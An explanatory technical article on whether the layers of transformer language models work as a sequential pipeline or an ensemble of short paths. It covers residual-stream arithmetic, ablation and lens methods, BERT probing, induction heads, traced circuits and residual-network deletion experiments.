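# Whether the layers of transformer language models work as a pipeline, an ensemble or both

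## How the layers of a transformer add to a shared vector

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Most of the network is a stack of layers that share one design but have different learned weights. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) studied versions of GPT-2 with 12 to 48 layers. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2026, has 93 layers, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

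The computer runs these layers one after another, but that doesn't settle whether layer 30 needs what layer 29 has just done. On the pipeline view, each layer needs what earlier layers produced, so layer 30 would take an intermediate result from layer 29 and work on it further. On the ensemble view, the output is a sum over many short routes through the network that depend little on one another, so layer 30 would add much the same thing to the output whether or not layer 29 had run. Both views start from the same arithmetic, in which every layer adds to a running total.

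### One token's route through the model

When the 48-layer GPT-2 processes the text "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", it first looks up each token in the embedding matrix, a table that holds a vector of 1,600 numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. It then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. For the last token, "of", the sum is $h_0$, the starting state of the residual stream, which is the vector that the model keeps for this position and that every layer adds to. Each of the other tokens has its own residual stream.

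A layer has two parts, or sublayers. The first, attention, is the only one that moves information between positions. It contains several heads. Each head gives a weight to the current position and to every earlier one, extracts a small vector from each of their streams, and takes the weighted average of these vectors. In the example, a head at "of" might bring over information from "Eiffel Tower". Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the heads work independently and their outputs add up. This is harder to see in the usual equations, which first join the heads' outputs into one long vector.

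The second sublayer is a feed-forward network, or MLP, which works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a non-linear function, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to get back to 1,600 numbers.

Neither sublayer takes in the stream as it stands. Each works on a normalised copy. In the version that most current models use, RMSNorm, the model divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. This removes the vector's overall length and keeps its direction. Only the copy changes; the stream itself passes on untouched, and the sublayer's output joins it by plain addition. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out the steps, which with layers numbered from 1 read:

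$$a_l = \text{Attention}_l(\text{Norm}(h_{l-1}))$$
$$m_l = \text{MLP}_l(\text{Norm}(h_{l-1} + a_l))$$
$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

The vector $a_l + m_l$ is the layer's write. In some models, such as Pythia, a family of open research models, attention and the MLP run at the same time on the same input, so the MLP does not receive the attention output from its own layer. The write is still the sum of the two outputs.

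After the last layer $L$, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which turns 1,600 numbers into 50,257 scores, one per token. These scores are the logits. The softmax function exponentiates them and divides by their total, which gives the next-token probabilities:

$$p = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{Norm}(h_L))$$

If all has gone well, "Paris" now has a high probability.

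### The sum and its origins

Write $g_l$ for everything that layer $l$ does between taking in the stream and adding to it. Then

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + g_l(h_{l-1})$$

and substituting each line into the next gives

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} g_l(h_{l-1}).$$

The notation shows only one position, but because of attention, $g_l$ also depends on the streams of earlier positions. For the 48-layer GPT-2, the final vector is exactly the embedding plus 48 writes. If the divisor in the last normalisation is held fixed, each write also adds its own contribution to the logit for "Paris". But the divisor depends on all the writes together, so this split describes one run of the model and does not predict what would happen if a write were missing.

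Designers adopted this arrangement because it makes deep networks trainable. In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) derived the same sum for image-recognition networks and contrasted it with a plain network, in which the signal passes through a long product of matrices. The sum holds only if addition is the only operation on the direct route from input to output. They then altered that route in a 110-layer network. The unaltered version misclassified 6.61% of test images. When they halved the old signal at every step, training failed, and when they halved both the old signal and the new contribution, the error was 12.35%.

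The original transformer normalised the shared vector after each addition, as *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) recounts. This scheme, called post-layer normalisation, rescales everything accumulated so far, so the vector is no longer a plain sum of the layers' outputs. Later versions preserve the sum by moving the normalisation inside the branch, before each sublayer, which is called pre-layer normalisation. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020), Xiong and colleagues proved that post-layer normalisation produces large gradients near the output at the start of training, which is why it needs a warm-up period with small learning steps. With pre-layer normalisation, they could drop the warm-up. *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) calls pre-layer normalisation the dominant design.

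At the start of training, all sublayers produce outputs of the same expected length, because normalisation fixes the size of their inputs. The shared vector grows as these outputs are added to it, so a late output changes its direction less than an early one does, as Csordás and colleagues explain. Training could compensate with larger weights in the later layers, but most training runs penalise large weights. This matters for every later measurement, because a late layer may have little effect simply because it adds to a long vector, whether the layers work as a pipeline or an ensemble.

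A few of the newest large models no longer follow the plain sum. DeepSeek-AI, in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describe a model that keeps several parallel streams per token, stacked in a matrix $X_l$, and updates them by

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l).$$

Here $A_l$ mixes the streams into one input for the layer $F_l$, $C_l$ distributes the layer's output over the streams, and $B_l$ mixes the old streams with one another. All three depend partly on the input. DeepSeek constrains $B_l$ so that each row and column sums to one. Each layer therefore still adds its output to the sum of the streams, but with a variable weight.

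Kimi K3 departs further from the plain sum. Its attention residuals give each sublayer its own weighted average of what came before, with learned weights that depend on the content. Su (2026) notes in *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* that the model groups its 93 layers into 8 blocks for this purpose. Outputs add up as usual within a block, and the weighting applies between blocks. In both designs the output is still a combination of the layers' writes, but the coefficients are no longer all one. Lad and colleagues and Csordás and colleagues ran their experiments on models that use the plain sum, such as GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Qwen.

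### Why the sum does not settle the question

Layer $l$ computes its write, $g_l(h_{l-1})$, from a vector that already contains all the earlier writes. So although the final vector is the sum of $h_0$ and 48 writes, this does not imply that the layers contribute independently.

A toy model with a single number in place of the vector shows how two models can have the same sum but respond differently when a layer is removed. The stream starts at 1, the first layer adds 2, and the second layer adds 3, which makes 6. The second layer could add 3 whatever its input is, or it could add a copy of its input, which here is also 3. If the first layer is removed, the model with the constant second layer gives 1 + 3 = 4, which is lower by the 2 that the first layer added. The model with the copying layer gives 1 + 1 = 2, which is lower by 4, because the second layer's input, and therefore the amount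 it adds, has also fallen by 2.

The same bookkeeping works for a real model. Remove the write of layer $s$, and let $\tilde{h}$ stand for the stream in the altered run. The final vector changes by

$$\tilde{h}_L - h_L = -g_s(h_{s-1}) + \sum_{l=s+1}^{L} \left[ g_l(\tilde{h}_{l-1}) - g_l(h_{l-1}) \right].$$

The first term is the missing write, and the rest is the reaction of all later layers. This reaction would be close to zero in a pure ensemble but could be much larger than the write in a pipeline. The additive identity holds in either case, so it cannot be used to distinguish them. The size of the reaction depends on the learned weights and has to be measured.

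Hewitt makes a related objection in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* to researchers who appeal to the "linearity" of the residual stream. Adding a vector to the stream at some layer changes all later writes in non-linear ways, because of the normalisation, the MLPs and the attention to other positions. He adds that a network without any residual connections can also be written as a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with weight one on the latest output and zero on all the others. More generally, the identity holds for any list of vectors of the same dimension, since the last vector always equals the first plus all the differences between consecutive vectors. A transformer differs in that the old stream passes through each layer unchanged. Hewitt grants that this may make it easier for training to find functions in which additions carry through smoothly, but regards that as an empirical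 question.

Elhage and colleagues describe the shared vector as a communication channel in which whatever a layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. Layer 30 can therefore use what layer 3 added without the 26 layers between having to pass it on. Because a layer can depend on layers that aren't its neighbours, a model could contain both long chains of dependence, as in a pipeline, and many layers that don't use each other's output, as in an ensemble.

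### The measuring tools

Most of the evidence comes from altering a trained model and observing how its output changes. Deletion, also called zero ablation, replaces what a layer adds to the stream with zero, so the stream passes the layer unchanged. Mean ablation, a milder variant, uses the layer's average addition instead. Swapping runs two adjacent layers in reverse order, which keeps every weight the same and changes only the two layers' inputs.

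Activation patching copies an internal vector from one run of the model into another at a chosen layer and position. For example, the vector might come from a run on the Eiffel Tower sentence and go into a run on the same sentence about the Colosseum. If the prediction then moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the vector carried information that the rest of the model used.

Other tools read the stream without changing the computation. Probing trains a small, usually linear, classifier to predict some property, such as whether a sentence is true, from the stream at a given layer. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that layer, but not that any later layer uses it.

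The logit lens applies the model's final step to an intermediate layer. It computes $\text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{Norm}(h_l))$, with $h_l$ in place of $h_L$, to get the prediction the model would make if it stopped at layer $l$. The method assumes that middle layers encode predictions in the same directions as the last layer, which is often false. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gives no plausible predictions for the open models BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Its remedy is to train a small correction for each layer.

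*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) compares the plain logit lens with a corrected lens in two models with 32 billion parameters. The corrected lens ranked the model's eventual choice first for about 20% of tokens as early as the first layer, while the plain lens found almost nothing until near the end. A flat logit-lens curve through the lower layers is therefore weak evidence that those layers contribute nothing to the prediction. The corrected lens may err in the opposite direction, because it is itself a trained probe and may detect a guess that the model has not yet used.

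Two numbers then express how far an output has moved. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two probability distributions over the vocabulary:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical and grows as $q$ gives less probability to tokens that are likely under $p$. With $p$ from the intact model and $q$ from the altered one, it measures how much a deletion changes the model's predictions. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts actual text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gave to the true next token, so a model that always split its probability evenly among 20 tokens, including the right one, would have a perplexity of 20. A deletion may change many individual predictions, giving a large KL divergence, and yet leave perplexity about the same.

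### What is at stake for interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to use a model's weights and internal vectors to work out which computation the model performs. Elhage and colleagues compare it to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. That comparison suits a pipeline, in which one layer produces an intermediate result and a later layer uses it. A researcher can look for the steps of a pipeline in order, and can test a proposed step by deleting it and seeing whether the later ones fail.

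An ensemble makes it harder to learn what a component does by deleting it. When many routes lead to the same answer, deleting one changes little, even if that route contributed to the answer in the intact model. If the output stays the same, a researcher can conclude that the deleted component does nothing only after ruling out that other parts of the model supply the same result. Csordás and colleagues describe the evidence in the literature as mixed, because models tolerate the loss or reordering of many of their layers, but interpretability researchers keep finding mechanisms that span several layers.

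## The pipeline view: each stage builds on the one before

In the pipeline view, layers pass on intermediate results that the embeddings do not contain, such as which person a pronoun refers to. The order of the layers matters because a layer that runs before its input is ready will produce the wrong output.

The pipeline view comes in two forms. In the first, the layers are distinct stages with different jobs. Older language software often worked this way. One program tagged each word as a noun, a verb and so on, a second used the tags to parse the sentence, and a third used the parse to work out who did what to whom. Lad and colleagues' proposal that language models work in four stages is another example of this form. In the second form, iterative refinement, successive layers work on the same estimate, each improving the version it receives.

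The two forms predict different effects from deleting a layer. To illustrate refinement, suppose the stream is a single number that should end up at 10, and each of three layers adds half of the remaining gap. Starting from 0, the stream goes to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75. Without the first layer, the other two take it to 5 and then 7.5. The final value is only 1.25 lower, although the deleted layer had added 5, because the remaining gap was larger and the later layers therefore added more. With distinct stages, the damage would grow. If the layer that identifies a state fails, the layer that looks up the state's capital will fail as well. A deletion that does little harm is therefore evidence against distinct stages but not against refinement.

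### BERT and the order of linguistic tasks

The best-known evidence for distinct stages comes from BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. BERT uses the text on both sides of a gap to fill in missing words, rather than predicting the next token. It also uses post-layer normalisation, so its residual stream is not a plain sum. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) looked for the steps of the older software in BERT's layers.

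They chose eight labelling tasks, including tagging parts of speech, finding phrases, labelling the grammatical links between words (dependencies), labelling who did what to whom (semantic roles), and deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing (coreference). For each task they trained a probe and left BERT's weights fixed. The probe received only the vectors of the words it had to label, so any information it had about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT.

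Their first measure gives the probe a weighted mix of all layers. For task $\tau$, the probe's input is

$$h_\tau = \gamma_\tau \sum_{l=0}^{L} s_\tau^{(l)} h_l$$

where the weights $s_\tau^{(l)}$ are positive and sum to one, and $\gamma_\tau$ is a learned scale. Training sets the weights together with the probe. The average layer number under these weights, $\sum_l l \, s_\tau^{(l)}$, then indicates where in the network the probe found the most useful information.

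This doesn't show how early a label becomes predictable, so they added a second measure. They trained one probe on layer 0 (the embeddings) alone, another on layers 0 and 1, another on layers 0 to 2, and so on up to the full model. Let $\Delta_\tau^{(l)}$ be the gain in score when layer $l$ joins the mix. The expected layer for the task is

$$\bar{E}_\tau = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l \, \Delta_\tau^{(l)}}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} \Delta_\tau^{(l)}}$$

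If the score rose by 6 points at layer 2 and by 2 points at layer 10, and nowhere else, the expected layer would be 4.

Both measures put parts of speech first, followed by phrases, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The order was broadly the same in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT, and each task tended to fall at the same relative depth in both.

However, the two measures point to different layers. In the 24-layer model, the largest gains for many tasks came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute this difference to easy examples that a probe can guess from shallow statistics. For instance, 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0. A task's expected layer therefore depends partly on how many hard examples its test set contains. Two of the semantic tasks also had no clear location,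 since their mixing weights were close to uniform across the network.

Individual sentences often departed from the average order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on the 12-layer BERT at first label "toronto" as a place. According to the conference poster by Tenney and colleagues, the probes identify "toronto" as the thing he smoked by layers 2 to 3, and its label changes from a place to an organisation, the sports team, between layers 3 and 7. The semantic role comes before the entity type here, the reverse of the usual order. A pipeline with a fixed order could not do this, but a model that keeps revising several estimates in light of one another could.

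De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, repeated the analysis in Dutch, using a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one that covers 104 languages, and found roughly the same order of tasks. They then examined one task, part-of-speech tagging, with a separate probe for each layer of each model. All 26 probes were right on 85% of the words, so any differences between them come from the remaining 1,720. Probes got better at recognising closed classes, such as conjunctions and determiners, up to about layer 6 and then levelled off. They kept improving on verbs for longer than on nouns, and got worse again at recognising adjectives and adverbs in later layers. So neither model finished tagging at a single stage and then passed the result on.

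In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined the probing results and concluded that the evidence for a neat separation into layers was inconclusive. Using their own probe, which also accounted for the word's position in the sentence, the stage of the probe's training and the random seed, they found regularities stronger than those tied to layer depth. They still thought that BERT's structure had a linguistic basis, but doubted that layer number was the best way to describe it.

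Even a perfectly clean order would not show that later layers use the earlier results. The 24-layer BERT keeps 1,024 numbers for each word, and a probe, which is a trained classifier, can find many facts in them that may play no part in the model's own computation. BERT might also work out coreference directly from the words, without using part-of-speech tags, and coreference would still appear later if working it out took more layers than tagging. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that observing a pattern "does not tell us how it is used".

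Researchers seem to have taken this objection seriously. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on what language models know about syntax. Among studies of BERT-like models, they counted 24 that used probes in 2022 and 9 in 2023, after an influential critique of the method. They suggest that growing awareness of probing's limitations may explain the decline.

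### Refining one estimate

Iterative refinement began as an explanation for a finding about image-recognition networks. Researchers could delete almost any layer of a trained residual network, or shuffle some of its layers, and lose little accuracy. This is hard to explain if every layer builds a new representation from the previous one.

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed that a group of successive layers works on one representation. The first layer of the group makes a rough estimate, and the rest improve it. Let $A_i$ be the value that feature $i$ is heading for, and let $a_i^k$ be the estimate after layer $k$ of the group. Their condition is that the estimates are right on average over all inputs:

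$$\mathbb{E}[a_i^k - A_i] = 0$$

What each layer adds to a feature must therefore average zero across images. A layer may raise the estimate for one image and lower it for another, but it may not change what the feature means. A test of this on 5,000 images used a 50-layer network whose layers fall into four groups. In the first three groups, the average error stayed close to zero and its spread shrank from layer to layer. The fourth group underestimated its targets.

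This supports the idea that neighbouring layers work on the same quantities, but it is weaker evidence that each layer uses the estimate it receives. If every layer added an independent noisy guess to a running average, the average error would still be zero and the spread would still shrink, even though no layer would depend on another.

Greff and colleagues still allowed for distinct stages. They placed the jumps to a new kind of representation between groups of layers, where the network changes the size of its vectors. A transformer keeps the same vector size from the first layer to the last, so nothing in its design marks where one stage might end and the next begin.

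Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave refinement a different definition, in terms of the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Let $\text{loss}(h)$ be the loss that the network would have if it applied its final step directly to the vector $h$. If each layer makes only a small change, then

$$\text{loss}(h_L) \approx \text{loss}(h_i) + \sum_{l=i+1}^{L} g_l(h_{l-1}) \cdot \frac{\partial\, \text{loss}(h_{l-1})}{\partial h_{l-1}}$$

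The last factor is the gradient, which points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training therefore encourages each layer's write to point the opposite way, so that it lowers the loss slightly. In measurements on four image networks, the cosine between writes and gradients was consistently negative, especially in the higher layers. A cosine of −1 would mean that a write points directly opposite the gradient, and 0 would mean that the two are at right angles.

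In two of the four networks, however, the first few layers made large changes to the vector, up to twice its original length, and deleting one of these layers could ruin the accuracy. Most higher layers made small changes, and deleting them did little harm. In the last few layers of the 110-layer network, much of the improvement came from images that had been narrowly misclassified. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that both forms occur in one network, with the lower layers forming new representations and the higher layers refining them.

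In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues repeated the gradient test on a language model, the 32-layer Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters. In every layer, the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time. Its size never exceeded 0.05, but the vectors had more than eight million entries, and random vectors of that length are almost exactly at right angles. Virtually all the real pairs had a cosine below −0.0006, compared with only 5% of random pairs.

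So each layer tends to improve the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. But a cosine of 0.05 means only 0.25% of the write's squared length lies along the gradient. The rest could include intermediate results that help only when a later layer uses them, which this test would not detect. The test also has the same weakness as the one by Greff and colleagues, because independent writes that each favoured the right answer would also point in the direction that lowers the loss.

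The logit lens makes the refinement visible. Applied to GPT-2, it gives guesses that get closer to the final prediction fairly steadily from layer to layer. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", for example, the intermediate guesses include the ending of "autoreceptor" before the model settles on "autoregressive". In the tuned lens, the correction that Belrose and colleagues train for each layer consists of a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$:

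$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

They trained the correction to match the model's final probabilities, not the true next token. This makes the lens less likely to learn facts about language that the model has not learned. They tested it on models with up to 20 billion parameters, and the perplexity of the lens's predictions fell from layer to layer.

The tuned lens is still a probe, but "Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also tested it by intervention. The paper found the directions in the stream that the lens relied on most at layer 18 of a smaller Pythia. It then erased each direction from the model's stream by setting it to its average value, and measured how much the model's final output changed. The rank correlation between a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model was 0.89. Every direction that mattered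 much to the lens also mattered to the model.

This partly answers the objection to probes, because the model does use what the lens detects. But later layers may not use it. Whatever is in the stream at layer 18 also reaches the output directly through the running sum, so erasing it would change the prediction even if every later layer ignored it. To show that one layer depends on another, an experiment has to separate the direct effect of a layer's write on the output from its effect on what later layers write.

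### Why an induction head needs two layers

The clearest case of such dependence is the induction head, a small mechanism that continues a pattern that has occurred before. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) defines the task as predicting B when the current token is A and B came next the last time A occurred. For example, if a text has mentioned the "Eiffel Tower" and now reaches "Eiffel" again, the prediction should be "Tower". For simplicity, this example treats each word as one token.

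Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in transformers that have attention but no MLPs. They occurred only in models with at least two layers, and work like this:

1. In the first layer, a head at "Tower" attends to the position just before it and adds a vector to the stream at "Tower". This vector encodes that the previous token was "Eiffel".
2. In the second layer, another head at the second "Eiffel" compares its own position with every earlier one. It gives a high weight to positions whose stream records "Eiffel" as the previous token. The first "Tower" is such a position.
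3. The same head copies the identity of that token, "Tower", into the stream at the second "Eiffel". This raises the logit for "Tower" as the next token.

The arithmetic of the second step shows why the order matters. A head scores an earlier position $j$ by multiplying a query vector $q$, which it computes from the current stream, with a key vector, which it computes from the stream at $j$. That stream is the sum of the token's embedding $x_j$ and the first layer's write $w_j$. Leaving out normalisation, the score is

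$$q \cdot W_K (x_j + w_j) = q \cdot W_K x_j + q \cdot W_K w_j$$

where $W_K$ is a learned matrix. The first term depends only on which token stands at $j$ and, if the embedding includes it, on its position. Only the second term contains information about the token before it. If the first layer's write is missing, or if the two layers swap places, the second head has no way to tell that "Tower" once followed "Eiffel". It will attend to the wrong positions and copy the wrong tokens.

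With a single layer, no $w_j$ is available. Elhage and colleagues show that a one-layer model without MLPs amounts to an ensemble of simple statistics. Some relate the next token to the current one, and others relate it to the current token and one earlier token. For example, "Tower" might become more likely when the current token is "the" and "Eiffel" appeared earlier in the text. The model has to store each such combination in its weights, whereas an induction head also works for pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training.

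A single layer could in principle solve the task in some other way, but *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proved that it would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer model that can solve it. To illustrate, suppose a sequence contains $n$ arbitrary bits, each preceded by a filler token, except for one bit that is preceded by a marker instead. The same marker appears again at the end of the sequence, and the correct prediction is the bit that followed the first marker.

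In a single layer, a head at the end of the text computes weighted sums over all positions. What a bit adds to these sums depends on the bit and its position, but not on whether the marker comes before it. The bits' total contribution is therefore the same wherever the first marker is. Since the model must be able to recover any one of the $n$ bits from this contribution, depending on where the marker is, the contribution has to carry $n$ bits of information. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) shows that the number of heads times the dimension times the number of bits of precision must therefore grow at least in proportion to $n$. A single layer may be enough for short texts, but for long ones, splitting the work into two successive steps allows a much smaller model.

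*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports that induction heads also occur in transformers much larger than toy models. They form abruptly early in training, just as the model becomes better at using earlier text. In small models without MLPs, deleting the heads showed that they cause much of this ability. For the large models, the evidence was mostly that the heads formed at the same time as the ability improved.

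### Longer chains in trained language models

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced a longer chain in the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. They gave the model sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary", the name that has occurred only once.

The chain starts at the second "John". Some heads in the first four layers detect directly that this name has occurred before. Previous-token heads in layers 3 and 5 and induction heads in layers 6 and 7 together detect the repetition through the induction mechanism. Heads in layers 8 and 9 then move this information to the last position, "to". There it changes the queries of heads in layers 10 and 11, which copy a name from the text into the prediction. The changed queries make these heads attend less to "John", so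 they copy "Mary".

Wang and colleagues tested directly whether heads depend on each other. They replaced what one head sends to a particular later head with its value from a sentence with different names, and held the other heads fixed. Any change in the output came through that connection. They also replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average. The remaining 26 heads, with the MLPs left in place, preserved 87% of the difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John".

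The longest route through this circuit has four steps, from a previous-token head to an induction head, then to a head that carries the result to the end of the prompt, and finally to a head that copies the name. Each step depends on the one before, but within a step several heads do much the same job. When Wang and colleagues removed the three main name-copying heads, other late heads took over and the logit difference fell by only about 5%, so someone who deleted only the last step might have concluded that it hardly mattered.

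*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) later found a chain of facts in a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The answer, "Austin", can be reached in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. A model could instead have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin, and would then need no intermediate result.

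To find out which it was, they trained a substitute for the model's MLPs that splits their activity into many features, each responding to a recognisable concept. They then traced which features contributed to which others on this prompt. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Together, the Texas features and features for "capital" activated features that promote the word "Austin". They confirmed the middle step in the original model. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", and with those for Georgia it answered "Atlanta".

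The swap is stronger evidence than a probe for "Texas" would have been, because it shows that later layers use whichever state is represented in the stream to produce its capital. But Lindsey and colleagues found that the Dallas features also contribute directly to "Austin", bypassing Texas, so the model combined a two-step chain with a one-step association that favoured the same word.

### How much of the computation is sequential

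These circuits show that a transformer is not just a collection of independent routes. They are much weaker evidence that most of its computation is sequential. One reason is that researchers chose to study repeated names and two-hop questions because these seem to require several steps. Lindsey and colleagues also reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the model might process the rest quite differently.

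The chains are also short, with two steps for an induction head and four for the "Mary" circuit, far fewer than the number of layers in most models. A 48-layer model could run many such chains side by side while most pairs of layers depended little on each other. Some predictions need no chain. Elhage and colleagues note that the direct route from the embedding to the output, which skips every layer, helps to predict "Obama" after "Barack".

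A short list of circuits may still account for more of a model's behavior than its length suggests. An induction head works for any repeated pair of tokens, and the "Mary" circuit uses induction heads as parts, so one sequential mechanism can be used in many kinds of text. Steps that depend on earlier ones may also be concentrated in the predictions people care about most. If nine tokens in ten were predictable from simple associations, an average over all tokens would make the model look like an ensemble, even if every hard inference required a chain of such steps.

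The circuit studies therefore show that models rely on sequential computation for some tasks, but they don't measure how much of the models' computation is sequential. To estimate that share, researchers have to intervene on every layer over a broad sample of text and measure how much this changes what later layers write.

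## The ensemble view: the output as a sum over many short paths

The ensemble view starts from all the routes through a model, whereas circuit studies follow a few. Because a signal can go through a layer or around it, a deep network contains many routes that are much shorter than the network itself. The idea that the network relies mainly on these short routes comes from research on image recognition. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) used it in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* to explain why trained residual networks still work after losing a layer.

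### Eight paths through three blocks

A residual image network consists of blocks, each of which adds its output to a running sum, as a transformer layer does. Let $y_0$ be the input of a network with three blocks, and let $f_i$ be the computation in block $i$. Substituting each step into the next gives

$$y_3 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big) + f_3\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0))\big)$$

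The input $y_0$ appears eight times on the right-hand side, once for each path through the network. The first $y_0$ skips every block, and the last goes through all three. Of the other six paths, three go through one block and three go through two.

At each block, a path either goes through or skips, so a network with $n$ blocks has $2^n$ paths. The number that go through exactly $k$ blocks is the binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{k}$, so path lengths are distributed like the number of heads in $n$ coin tosses. In a network with 54 blocks, the average path goes through 27, more than 95% of paths go through between 19 and 35, and only one goes through all 54.

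### Deleting and shuffling blocks in an image network

Veit and colleagues trained a network with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Image researchers call it a 110-layer network because they count each set of weights as a layer, and every block contains two. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer version of VGG, an older design in which each layer receives only the previous layer's output.

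Deleting any single layer of VGG reduced its accuracy to that of random guessing. Deleting a block from the residual network made no noticeable difference, unless it was one of the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution, and then the damage was modest. A 200-layer network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection, gave similar results. Veit and colleagues explain the contrast by counting paths. VGG has only one path, so any deletion breaks it. In the residual network, a deletion removes only the half of the paths that go through the deleted block.

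They then deleted several blocks at random. The error rose smoothly, to about 20% with ten blocks missing, compared with 6.1% for the intact network. With 20 missing, performance dropped severely. Ten deletions leave $2^{44}$ of the $2^{54}$ paths, or about one in a thousand (the paper's figure of one in a million is a slip). Long paths suffer most, because a path survives only if it avoids every deleted block. When $d$ of $n$ blocks are missing, the surviving share of paths of length $x$ is

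$$\frac{\binom{n-d}{x}}{\binom{n}{x}}$$

With ten of 54 blocks missing, 34% of the paths through five blocks remain intact, compared with 8% of those through 11 and 0.04% of those through 27.

In a third experiment, Veit and colleagues swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks, which moved some late transformations ahead of early ones. The error again rose smoothly as the order became more scrambled. They compare residual networks to ensembles because a group of separately trained models that vote on the answer also gets worse gradually as models are removed, but they grant that residual networks are not strict ensembles.

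In the reviews on the NIPS page for *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016), one reviewer offered a simpler explanation for the gradual decline in performance. Each block's output may be small compared with the sum of all the blocks' outputs, as in the late layers of a transformer. The reviewer had run experiments on deep residual networks that confirmed this.

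### Which paths carry the gradient

Training adjusts a network's weights by passing a gradient backwards from the output. For the gradient, the sum over paths is exact. By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to the input is

$$\frac{\partial y_n}{\partial y_0} = (I + J_n)(I + J_{n-1}) \cdots (I + J_1)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $J_i$ is the derivative of $f_i$ at the input that block $i$ received. Multiplying out the brackets gives $2^n$ terms, one per path.

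To find out which of these terms matter, Veit and colleagues ran images forward through the full trained network. On the backward pass, they sent the gradient through the computation in $k$ randomly chosen blocks and around all the others, taking 1,000 measurements for each $k$. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks it passed through. They multiplied its average size at each path length by the number of paths of that length to get the total for that length. Almost all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks (10 to 34 layers, as image researchers count them), which make up only 0.45% of all paths.

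Adding up the sizes of the gradients in this way ignores their directions. If gradients from different paths point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and a large group of paths loses more to cancellation than a small one. The number of paths increases with length up to a length of 27, so accounting for cancellation would shift the emphasis to even shorter paths.

Next they trained a network from scratch with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active for each batch of images, so the path lengths centred on 11.5. It misclassified 5.96% of test images, compared with 6.10% for a normally trained network, a difference that was not statistically significant. They concluded that training does not need the long paths. But each batch could still pass through 23 blocks in sequence, so the result shows that training does not need chains of 54 steps, but not whether 12 would be enough.

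Leaving out random blocks also trains the remaining ones to work without them, so the retrained network could have been more like an ensemble than the original. Veit and colleagues checked a related case, a network trained with stochastic depth, which also skips random blocks. It withstood deletions only slightly better than a normally trained network.

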